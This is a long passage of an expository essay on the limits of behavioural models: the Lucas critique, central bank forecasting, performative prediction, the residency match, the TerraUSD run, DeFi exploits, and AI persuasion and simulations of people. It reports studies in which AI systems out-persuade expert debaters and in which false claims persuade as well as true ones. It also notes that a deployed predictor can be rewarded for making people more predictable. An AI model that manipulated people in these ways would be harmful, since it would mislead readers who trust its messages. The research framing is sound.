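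Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez tested this in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007). They fitted a DSGE model to American data and let its parameters change over time. The price-setting parameters changed, and their movements were correlated with inflation. The correlation doesn't prove that policy caused the changes, but one would expect it if the critique also applied to the models meant to answer it.

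A modeller could drop the assumption about expectations and allow a range of values, as engineers do for other drivers. If people expect anything between 0 and 10 per cent when inflation is 6, the example gives output between 2 per cent below normal and 3 per cent above. That range is safe to rely on, but a government can't tell from it whether its policy will help or harm.

### Forecasting in calm years and in a crisis

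Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, compared forecasts from the Smets–Wouters DSGE model with those of US Federal Reserve staff and of a statistical model with almost no economic theory. For each forecast date between 1992 and 2004, they used only the data available at the time. The DSGE model had smaller errors than the others at most horizons, as earlier studies had found.

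Yet all three methods forecast poorly. The DSGE model's forecasts explained 13 per cent of the variation in inflation for the current quarter and between 0 and 2 per cent for later quarters. Always predicting the average for the whole period did about as well and often better, although nobody could have known that average in advance. Six quarters ahead, the model's 95 per cent range for annual inflation was 3.6 percentage points wide, which Edge and Gürkaynak considered of little use for policy.

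They nevertheless offer a good defence of the model. A thermostat that works well leaves only small random changes in a room's temperature, and nobody can forecast those. Similarly, if a central bank reacts strongly to every sign of inflation, only the unpredictable changes in inflation remain. Even a correct model of the economy would then forecast inflation no better than a constant. But they admit that a wrong model would also do no better, so the calm years can't show whether the model is correct.

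The thermostat also hides cause and effect. In a house with a perfect thermostat, the boiler burns more gas on cold days, and the indoor temperature doesn't change. Someone with only the records of gas use and indoor temperature would find no connection between them and might conclude that the boiler does nothing. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to learn the effect of interest rates from the years when central banks used them well.

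The calm ended with the recession of 2007–09. Edge and Gürkaynak extended their comparison to 2010, using a monthly poll of about 50 professional forecasters because the Federal Reserve's forecasts were still secret. The DSGE model, the statistical model and the professionals all failed to predict the recession and then underestimated its severity. The professionals did better as each quarter approached, because they saw monthly figures and news. The DSGE model had no financial sector, so it couldn't represent a banking crisis, and it had no floor on interest rates, so it produced rates far below zero. Edge and Gürkaynak expected the next models to include both features and to explain the recession better. They warned that this would prove little, because the test of a model is the first business cycle after its creation.

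### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The next large test came after the pandemic, when British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, against a target of 2 per cent. The Bank of England asked Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he compared its record with those of other central banks. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of year-ahead inflation forecasts, in percentage points.

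| | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of British inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

The Bank of England's errors became seven times as large. A bound on inflation derived from the 2015 to 2019 record would have failed badly, as the statistical guarantee for the brake would if the road or the software changed.

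Bernanke mainly blames events that nobody predicted. Wholesale gas in Britain rose by 520 per cent between the start of 2021 and August 2022. The Bank's forecasts also assume that energy prices follow the futures markets and that the government does only what it has announced. In February 2021 the Bank therefore had to assume that the state would stop paying furloughed workers' wages, although almost everyone expected an extension. The government extended the scheme, and unemployment was lower than forecast. The Bank's software made it hard to rerun old forecasts and separate errors caused by such assumptions from errors caused by the model.

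The Bank's main DSGE model, COMPASS, also relies on a suspect assumption. It fixes long-run expectations of inflation at 2 per cent, so in its simulations inflation tends to return to the target. In the one-line model, an economist who kept πᵉ at 2 would predict a gain from 6 per cent inflation every year, which is the mistake Lucas described. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* argues that the Bank first treated the inflation as temporary probably because it trusted too much in such "anchored" expectations. The assumption in COMPASS can't be the whole explanation, because outside forecasters made nearly identical errors without using the model, although they may also have believed that expectations were anchored.

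By the time of the review, the Bank had stopped using COMPASS to predict the effects of interest rates, the kind of task economists had developed DSGE models for. It used a looser model of households, companies and banks instead. Bernanke writes that perhaps the most important remaining use of COMPASS was to combine the results of other models with human judgements and ensure that the accounting relationships held.

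Bernanke recommended replacing or thoroughly rebuilding COMPASS, modelling expectations from evidence without assuming they stay anchored, and publishing alternative scenarios beside the central forecast. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of his recommendations. Lombardelli (2024), the deputy governor for monetary policy, presented the plan in a speech, *Managing the present, shaping the future*. In May 2025 the Bank's quarterly report included two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Scenarios help readers see what a forecast depends on, but they don't make the model more accurate.

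Coroneo (2026), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the recent errors. This is little help to anyone who needs a bound on inflation, because a forecast can beat its benchmarks and still miss by 4.6 points.

### When a model changes its own data

The critique applies to any model that people act on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives it a general form for machine learning. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper's example is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges them higher interest, which makes them more likely to default.

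In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses parameters θ that make the average error small on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with D(θ), the data that appear when people make decisions using the model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), for Z drawn from D(θ)

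Here ℓ is the loss, the size of the error on one case Z. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

Suppose 4 per cent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank ignored its predictions, and each percentage point of predicted default raises the interest rate enough to add half a point of actual default. The bank predicts 4 per cent and sees 6. It retrains, predicts 6 and sees 7, then predicts 7 and sees 7.5. The predictions approach 8 per cent, where the predicted and actual rates match. At that rate, twice as many people default as would have if the bank had ignored its predictions.

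Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The number ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, the most that the distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ as the parameters move away from their best value, and its slope must not change faster than β when either the parameters or the data change. (This β is unrelated to Lucas's.) For a single number and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the example ε is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to 8 per cent. If each extra percentage point of predicted default raised actual default by a point or more, the predictions would climb without settling.

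The one-line model of inflation is exactly at that limit. Suppose the government always aims for output 2 per cent above normal, and economists re-estimate the constant in the equation whenever people have adjusted. Using the first equation, 0.5π − 1, the government chooses 6 per cent inflation. Once people expect that, the equation becomes 0.5π − 3, and the government needs 10 per cent, then 14. Each new constant is the previous one minus 2, so a change in the old constant changes the new one by the same amount, and ε is 1. Retraining never settles, because no stable model exists while the government keeps its aim, and frequent updating would not reveal that the aim is impossible.

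Retraining can also fail to settle when people's reactions switch suddenly. Suppose a traffic app predicts how congested a road will be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and all drivers avoid the road if the prediction is 0.5 or higher. If the app predicts 1, the road empties, so the retrained model predicts 0 and everybody takes the road. Perdomo and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that a stable model may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that instability can arise quickly when the data respond discontinuously to the model.

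Optimal models have a different problem. In another of the paper's examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time if predictions had no effect, and each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50 adds a tenth of a point. The stable model predicts 72.2 per cent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal model predicts 75 per cent, although the true figure is then 72.5, because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, and this outweighs the small error it introduces. If the coin stands for people, a developer who minimises prediction error after deployment is rewarding the model for making people easier to predict, whether or not that is good for them.

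The theorem assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This fails when people take years to learn a policy, because the data from the first year differ from the data from the fifth. The theorem also requires a loss with a single well-shaped minimum, and a neural network's loss generally doesn't have one as a function of its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as responding to the network's predictions instead of its parameters. Applying the theorem also requires knowing ε. Perdomo and colleagues ran their experiments on real credit records, but they chose how the borrowers would react. Measuring ε for actual borrowers would mean deploying different models and observing how people respond.

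### Responses that economists can rely on or measure

Some economic regularities survive intervention. Raising cigarette taxes has consistently reduced smoking, though by varying amounts, in many countries under many kinds of government. Lucas himself expected β, the willingness to shift work over time, to be reasonably stable and similar in countries at the same level of development. His critique also implies another regularity. If people's expectations are right on average, inflation surprises and the extra output they produce average zero over the years, whatever average inflation a government chooses.

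Even the most reliable regularities can have limits that nobody knows in advance. A bank that needs dollars for three months can borrow them directly. It can also borrow euros, exchange them for dollars, and fix today the rate for changing the money back. For years the two routes cost almost exactly the same, because traders could profit from any difference. Textbooks treated this *covered interest parity* almost as a law. Lasting gaps have appeared since the 2008 crisis, and Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan (2018) attribute them largely to a change in policy, new regulations that made the trade expensive for banks.

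Economists can also run a step test, as the engineer did at the chemical plant. In Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied one-off gifts of about 1,000 dollars to more than 10,500 poor households, in an experiment that covered 653 villages and randomised which ones received money first. The gifts amounted to over 15 per cent of the local economy. Each dollar raised local output by about two and a half dollars, neighbours who had received nothing also gained, and prices hardly rose. Because the experiment intervened on whole local economies, it measured the reactions of shopkeepers and neighbours as well as recipients.

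A trial that leaves out such reactions can mislead. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested a French programme that helped young graduates find work, and randomly varied the share of jobseekers offered help in each area. Those offered help found stable jobs more often than those who weren't, but partly at the expense of others looking for the same jobs. A simple comparison of the two groups would have overstated the programme's benefit to the country.

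Results like these hold under conditions close to those of the test. The Kenyan villagers knew that the money would come only once, and by Lucas's reasoning they would have spent a permanent income differently. National policies are even harder to test, because a country has one central bank and one interest rate, with no second economy to serve as a control. Economists partly solve this problem by studying the part of each interest-rate decision that financial markets had not foreseen. This measures the effect of a surprise, but people come to expect a policy that the bank follows for years.

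## The medical residency match and the TerraUSD stablecoin

Some institutions have rules so exact that a computer carries them out. An analyst can reason about these rules like any other program and prove what they do with every possible input, though the inputs still come from people.

### How the match works

New doctors in the United States get their first hospital posts, called residencies, through the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Applicants rank hospital programmes, the programmes rank applicants, and an algorithm assigns applicants to programmes. *Natural interviewing equilibria in matching settings* reports 37,425 first-year positions in 2023.

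NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* explains that the algorithm tries each applicant's choices in order of preference. A programme that has ranked the applicant tentatively accepts her if it has a free place. If it is full but prefers her to someone it has already accepted, she takes that person's place, and the algorithm tries the next choice on his list. All acceptances remain tentative until the algorithm has processed every applicant's list.

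Suppose three applicants want places at three hospitals, which have one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | Lake | City | Hill |
| Cara | City | Lake | Hill |
| City | Cara | Ana | Ben |
| Lake | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| Hill | Ana | Ben | Cara |

- Ana tries City, which is empty and accepts her.
- Ben tries Lake, which accepts him.
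- Cara tries City, which prefers her and drops Ana.
- Ana tries Lake, which prefers her and drops Ben.
- Ben tries City, which prefers to keep Cara, and then Hill, which accepts him.

Cara gets City, Ana gets Lake and Ben gets Hill. This result is *stable*, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned match.

Ana still got into Lake after trying for City first, because Lake's acceptance of Ben was only tentative. Some school systems have used a different rule, the Boston mechanism, under which each acceptance is final. Lake would then have given its place to Ben in the first round, and Ana would have ended up at Hill, so she would have done better to put Lake first.

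Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981, and Alvin Roth in 1982, that an applicant in a match like the NRMP's can never gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. The proof uses the fact that, for given lists, every stable result leaves the same applicants without a place. Suppose Ana could get some hospital H with a false list but would do worse with her true one. She could then also get H by listing only H. If she instead submitted her true list cut off after H, every hospital on it would reject her, and the result would still be stable if she listed only H. The same lists would then have two stable results, one with Ana placed and one without, which contradicts that fact.

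Hospitals have no such guarantee and can sometimes gain by submitting a dishonest list. Suppose Ana prefers City and Ben prefers Lake, while City prefers Ben and Lake prefers Ana. If everyone submits an honest list, both applicants get their first choices. If City leaves Ana off its list, she goes to Lake, which drops Ben for her, and Ben goes to City, its first choice. A general theorem shows that no stable procedure can make honesty always best for everyone on both sides. *The problem of organ transplantation based on three-sided stable matching* applies this theorem to patients waiting for organs.

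### What medical students did

The theorem shows that honest lists are best for applicants, but applicants may still submit other lists. Researchers can't check this directly in the real match because they don't know applicants' true preferences. So Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, ran a simulated match with medical students in which money determined the preferences.

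The researchers approached all 147 accredited medical schools in the United States and Puerto Rico, and 25 agreed to forward an invitation to their graduating students. Of the roughly 3,300 students who received it, 1,714 completed the task and passed the checks. The students had just submitted their lists for the 2017 match and did not yet know the results.

Each student competed with 49 simulated students for ten places at each of five imaginary programmes. A place at the best programme paid a $50 gift card, and the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. Students without a place got $5. Everyone had some chance at every programme, so the best strategy was to list all five from highest payment to lowest.

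Of the 1,714 students, 399 (23.3 per cent) submitted a different list. Most of them changed the order of the programmes, and the rest left some out. The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the honest students, but misreporting explains only part of the gap. The experimenters had given each student a random test score, which the programmes took into account. Students with low scores earned less and also misreported more often. In the second-lowest tenth of scores, 28.6 per cent misreported, compared with 14.0 per cent in the second-highest.

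Students who did worse on a reasoning test also misreported more often, and women misreported more often than men, by eight percentage points. Students who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were about 12 percentage points more likely to be honest, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Distrust of the algorithm can't explain much of the misreporting, since 97.3 per cent of students trusted the NRMP to run it honestly.

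Students may rank programs more carefully when their careers are at stake than when a gift card is. But those who said they had misreported in the real match also did so more often in the experiment (33.0 against 22.6 per cent). *Suboptimal behavior in strategy-proof mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2018) also found evidence of futile misreporting in the real match. In a survey of 140 students at a single medical school, reported in *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020), 63 per cent said that how competitive they thought they were would influence their lists at least moderately.

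The algorithm's result is stable only for the lists it receives. If Ana puts Lake first because she expects City to reject her, but City has ranked her first, she goes to Lake even though she and City prefer each other.

### A dollar's worth of LUNA

A *stablecoin* is a digital token that is supposed to keep a constant price, usually one dollar. Issuers of the largest stablecoins back them with assets such as US government debt. TerraUSD (UST), issued by Terraform Labs, relied on a swap rule instead. Anyone could exchange one UST for one dollar's worth of a second token, LUNA, at the market price, or do the reverse. A program destroyed the tokens handed in and created the ones given out.

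If UST fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, swap it for a dollar's worth of LUNA and sell the LUNA for a profit of two cents, less fees. Their purchases would push UST back towards a dollar.

The program could never run out of LUNA, because it created the LUNA itself. But each new token dilutes the others. Suppose that buyers value all the LUNA in existence at V dollars in total, however many tokens there are. There are N tokens, and people redeem U units of UST at once. They need n new tokens that are together worth U dollars after the swap. The price is then V/(N + n), so nV/(N + n) must equal U. This gives

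n = NU/(V − U)

and a price of (V − U)/N. With a billion LUNA worth $20 billion in total, the results are:

| UST redeemed | New LUNA | Price of LUNA afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.33 billion | $15 |
| 10 billion | 1 billion | $10 |
| 15 billion | 3 billion | $5 |
| 19 billion | 19 billion | $1 |
| 20 billion | No number is enough | – |

The promise fails when U reaches V. It can fail earlier because V depends on confidence, and LUNA holders who expect redemptions have a reason to sell before they happen.

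The calculation assumes that buyers ignore the outstanding UST when they value LUNA. Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023), in *Anatomy of a Run*, explain that fully rational investors would treat UST as a claim on LUNA and pay less for LUNA from the start, so redemptions would not lower its price. In the example, LUNA would trade at (V − U)/N before anyone redeemed, and its total value could be below that of UST while every UST could still be redeemed for a dollar. The promise can therefore be sound or broken at the same market figures, depending on whether buyers of LUNA have taken the outstanding UST into account. Liu and colleagues found that many participants on social media priced LUNA largely without regard to UST.

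### The run of May 2022

Anchor, a lending program on Terra's blockchain, paid 19.5 per cent a year on UST deposits, when comparable programs paid 2 to 3 per cent. Borrowers' payments didn't cover this interest, and by April 2022 the subsidy needed to make up the difference had reached $6 million a day. By early May, about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion UST in existence were in Anchor. Its interest rate had just started to come down, and LUNA had been falling along with other cryptocurrencies.

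Liu and colleagues reconstructed the collapse from the blockchain's public records:

- On 7 May, two accounts withdrew between 375 and 400 million UST from Anchor, and other large holders followed. All LUNA together was worth only about $4 billion more than all UST.
- Late on 9 May the two values became equal, and UST fell to 75 cents. Terraform and its foundation spent about $2.5 billion trying to hold the price.
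- Between 11 and 13 May, the supply of LUNA rose from under one billion to 5.89 trillion tokens, and LUNA became almost worthless.
- By the end of 13 May, UST was below 20 cents and Terra had suspended the swap.

In that week people swapped 7.42 billion UST, worth $4.65 billion at market prices. Accounts with more than 10 million UST in Anchor lost 26 per cent on average, while those with less than 1,000 lost 76 per cent. Some small holders bought more UST as its price fell. Liu and colleagues think a single attacker was unlikely to have caused the run, but they can't say whether it was inevitable. Large holders could watch each other's withdrawals on the public record, which sped up the run.

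UST had already fallen about 10 per cent below a dollar in May 2021 and recovered, which people took as a sign that the system was stable. But Terraform made nearly all the swaps, and presumably kept the LUNA instead of selling it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleges that a trading firm also bought more than 62 million UST to restore the price. The recovery was therefore evidence that Terraform could rescue UST, and by 2022 there was far too much UST for another rescue. As in the Lucas critique, the data came from conditions that no longer applied.

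Until Terra suspended the swap, the program followed its rules, including charging higher fees as more people used it. Someone could have proved that it would always pay out a dollar's worth of LUNA at the reported price. Proving that UST was worth a dollar would also have required showing that enough people would still want LUNA after others had redeemed billions of UST. The NRMP's algorithm also placed every applicant correctly according to the lists. In both cases the weak point was the model of the participants. The designers of the match assumed that applicants would be honest if they could not gain by misreporting, and Terraform assumed that traders would defend the price.

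### What verification of financial contracts covers

Terra's swap was a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and move money without a bank. Developers often can't change such a program once it is running, so it helps to check the code beforehand.

*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) divides smart contract flaws into two kinds. Generic flaws follow recognisable patterns, whatever the contract is for. For example, a contract might send a customer her money before it reduces her recorded balance, so that her program can request the money again before the balance changes. Flaws in business logic, such as a badly chosen incentive or a price feed that somebody can manipulate, depend on what the contract is meant to do.

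Verification tools do well on generic flaws. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) reports that one tool found every vulnerability in a benchmark of Solidity contracts, with no false alarms. But the benchmark's designers had picked contracts with known flaws, so nobody can infer the tool's success rate on new contracts. The survey also cites a finding that audited protocols accounted for only 10.8 per cent of the money lost to hacks, which means little without knowing what share of all the money was in audited protocols.

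Business logic is harder to check. *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) describes attacks on exchange rates and share calculations that current detection tools can miss.

On 3 November 2025, attackers drained more than $100 million across nine blockchain networks from Balancer, an exchange where people trade against shared pools of tokens, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Several firms had audited Balancer, and one of them, Certora, had proved properties of the affected type of pool in 2022. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains why the proofs didn't prevent the attack.

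Each pool issues shares in its contents. Certora had proved that users never hold more shares than exist, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Both properties resemble conservation laws. But when a customer asked for an exact amount of a token, the pool rounded the converted amount down, so it charged slightly too little. The developers had written in a code comment that the effect should be minimal.

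That was true in a full pool. If the conversion factor is 1.05, a customer who asks for 17 units should be charged for 17.85, but the pool rounds this down to 17, an error of almost 5 per cent. For 17 billion units, the rounding error is negligible. The attackers borrowed shares from the pool, used them to take out most of its tokens, and then traded while it was nearly empty. The rounding errors lowered the calculated value of the shares, so the attackers could repay their debt for less.

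The rounding error was a matter of arithmetic, but the pool was nearly empty because someone had deliberately drained it. Ordinary customers would rarely push a pool so far outside the conditions its developers had in mind, but attackers look for such conditions. Certora had also simplified the pool's mathematics for its proof, and it says this kind of simplification can hide small rounding errors. It named two further properties that would have revealed the flaw. One is that a customer who swaps one token for another and back should never end up with more than she started with. Certora checked this property for Balancer's newer version, but only on simplified pools, because the real calculations were too complex for its prover.

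Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, try to define economic safety without listing such properties one by one. They consider the most an adversary could take from a set of contracts, and call a new contract secure if its interactions with those already on the blockchain don't increase the amount that can be taken from it. Like the nondeterministic models of other drivers, this definition covers everything the adversary could do, so nobody has to predict her attack. It would not have ruled out Terra's collapse, since most of the loss came from people no longer wanting LUNA.

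### Institutions that need less from people

Engineers often build a machine to fit their model. People who design institutions can do something similar by choosing rules that stay safe under many kinds of behaviour. The match is an example. Under the Boston mechanism, Ana's best list depends on what the others do, but under the NRMP's rule it depends only on her own preferences.

The obvious redesign for a stablecoin is to hold a dollar in reserve for every token. The last person to redeem then gets as much as the first, so nobody needs to rush to redeem because others are doing so. Instead of relying on a model of what millions of people believe, an auditor can investigate whether the reserves are worth what the issuer claims and who can release them.

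Reserves can fail on either question. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents over a weekend because part of its reserves was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just collapsed. In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, whose audited contract held the assets backing its tokens. According to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026), the contract worked as designed, but it released assets with approval from a single outside verifier, which the attacker had compromised. Runtime Verification sells formal modelling and argues that a model would have exposed this dependence. That is plausible, but only if the modellers had thought to include the verifier.

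A stablecoin with extra collateral still needs a model of behaviour if someone has to sell the collateral in a crisis. MakerDAO's stablecoin, Dai, is lent against cryptocurrency worth more than the loan, and a program auctions the collateral when its value falls too far. In March 2020, ether, the main collateral, lost more than half its value in 36 hours. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that the program started 4,447 auctions while only about four bidders were active. One ran out of Dai and another had technical problems, and bids of almost nothing won many of the auctions. The loss was about 5.4 million Dai.

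MakerDAO covered almost all of the shortfall by selling newly created tokens, the same method that failed for Terra. The sale worked because the shortfall was small compared with what buyers thought the tokens were worth. MakerDAO then changed the auction rules and accepted USDC as collateral, which made the system depend more on a company's reserves and less on finding bidders.

The match could also offer simpler choices, but it would have to give up stability to make honesty obviously best. Economists call a procedure *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever a participant could first depart from honesty, the best result she could get by departing is no better than the worst she could get by staying honest. In an auction where the price rises step by step, a bidder can easily see that she should stay until the price passes what the item is worth to her, because she gets nothing if she leaves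 early and risks overpaying if she stays too long. Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that no stable procedure for matching two sides can be obviously strategy-proof. The NRMP can still give participants better advice while keeping the match stable.

A bank with full reserves keeps every deposit in cash, so it cannot lend that money to someone buying a house. Most countries therefore let banks lend deposits and insure the depositors. Insured depositors have little reason to join a run, whatever they expect other depositors to do. They also have little reason to watch what the bank does with their money, so regulators have to do it.

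## Simulated people and the effects of what an AI says

A chatbot that only writes text affects the world through what its readers do, so proving that it does no harm requires a model of those readers.

### The same answer for two readers

Suppose a woman with a headache asks a chatbot whether she can take two more paracetamol tablets, and it answers "yes". That answer is fine if she has taken two tablets today, but it puts her liver at risk if she has already taken eight, the usual daily maximum for an adult. The message is the same in both cases, so no measurement of it can tell them apart, and no limit on the message itself, like the 80-decibel limit for a loudspeaker, can make it safe.

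Engineers can still prove things about the text itself without a world model. For example, they could prove that the chatbot never recommends more than eight paracetamol tablets a day. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a check covers only the relation between inputs and outputs, while people usually care about outcomes. The rule doesn't help a reader who has liver disease and doesn't mention it, or one who forgets that her cold remedy also contains paracetamol.

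A rule that covered all such readers would need a very detailed world model. An alternative is to forbid the system from giving advice it believes to be harmful. Enforcing this would require finding out what a neural network believes, which nobody can yet do reliably, and the system could still be wrong about the tablets. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about cases such as advising someone to leave a secure job.

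Engineers avoided having to predict what other drivers would do by allowing for any action within physical limits. This doesn't work for people reading an AI's messages. After reading "drink some water", a person can still do anything she could have done before, including drive into a wall, so a model that allows for every response would reject every message. A useful guarantee has to include how likely each response is and how the message changes that likelihood. Chu and colleagues say that beliefs, goals and norms govern the social world. Messages work by changing these, and no instrument measures them directly.

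### How far a conversation moves people

A crude model of the reader would be enough if conversations with chatbots hardly affected anyone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

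The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
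|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.

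Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages reduced their effect. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When they held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average effect.

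A developer could enforce such a cap in software. But the capped AI still moved people by almost ten points, and a cap on length would not stop the chatbot from answering "yes" to the woman with the headache.

Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants' impression that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). These results are evidence against a designer's assumption that readers will reject false statements. Boeing made a similar assumption when it relied on pilots to counter a wrong nose-down command.

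Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about single conversations, but less so about decisions people make the same day, such as a donation or a dose of medicine. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a chat, and other people may respond differently.

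Like step tests in chemical plants, these experiments measure a response to an intervention. They give average responses for specific topics, AI systems and participants. Predicting how a new message will affect a particular reader requires a more general model.

### A model trained on psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur from the language model Llama 3.1 (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, and trained Llama further to predict those choices.

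Binz and colleagues measured Centaur's accuracy by the *negative log-likelihood*, which is the average of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. A perfect model scores 0, and a coin toss between two options scores 0.69. On participants whose data they had kept out of training, Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and the psychologists' own specialised models 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the chosen option a probability of 64 per cent, and the specialised models 57 per cent. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur mainly with other models, not with people who repeat an experiment, and they estimated separately how predictable the choices were.

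The researchers then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. In the *two-step task*, participants choose a spaceship, which usually flies to a particular planet, and look for treasure where it lands. Centaur had been trained on this task, but not on a version with magic carpets instead of spaceships. On the carpet version it scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the specialised model (lower is better). It also did better on a gambling task with three options, when the training data had included only two, and it beat the original Llama on logic puzzles, a subject the researchers had left out of the training data.

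In most of these tests, Centaur saw a participant's earlier choices and predicted the next one, much as the orbit network predicted a planet's next position from earlier ones. Binz and colleagues also ran a harder test in which Centaur saw only its own earlier choices instead of a participant's. In a gambling task, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 for Centaur, 52.8 for people). In the two-step task, it reproduced the range of human strategies, from careful planning to repeating whatever had just worked.

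Critics found tasks where Centaur did worse. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. The paper reports that a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did, and that Centaur kept following the old rule, or abandoned the right one, much more often than people do.

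Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed the instructions from some of the experiments or replaced them with misleading ones. In some cases Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, because later choices can be predicted well from earlier ones, whatever the instructions were. This may also explain part of Centaur's success with the magic carpets experiment, which had a new story but the same structure. People who receive different instructions behave differently, and a message from a chatbot is in effect a new instruction. A simulator that partly ignores instructions could therefore miss the effect that a safety proof needs to bound.

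Other critics doubt that researchers can learn much about the mind from Centaur. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the two-step task without training them on it, and those models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that such a model could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur performs the same task in all 160 experiments, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, but accepts that it may keep getting better at predicting such stories.

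An engineer could accept all three criticisms and still use Centaur, because she needs a simulator that responds to a new message as a person would, by whatever means. The card-sorting result matters more to her. Centaur did well on the magic carpet task and badly on the card-sorting task, and nobody could have predicted this from the model beforehand, so its range of validity can only be found by testing it on one task at a time.

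### Copies of particular people

A model of people in general may be wrong about the woman with the headache. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to simulate individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. They compared its answers with the person's own on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

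People are not perfectly consistent, so the participants answered the questions again two weeks later. They gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time. The simulations matched them 69 per cent of the time, which is 85 per cent as often. The 85 per cent figure sounds impressive, but its floor is high. In a 2026 version of the study, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues give these figures:

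| Source of the answers | Match with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given a few demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained further on participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

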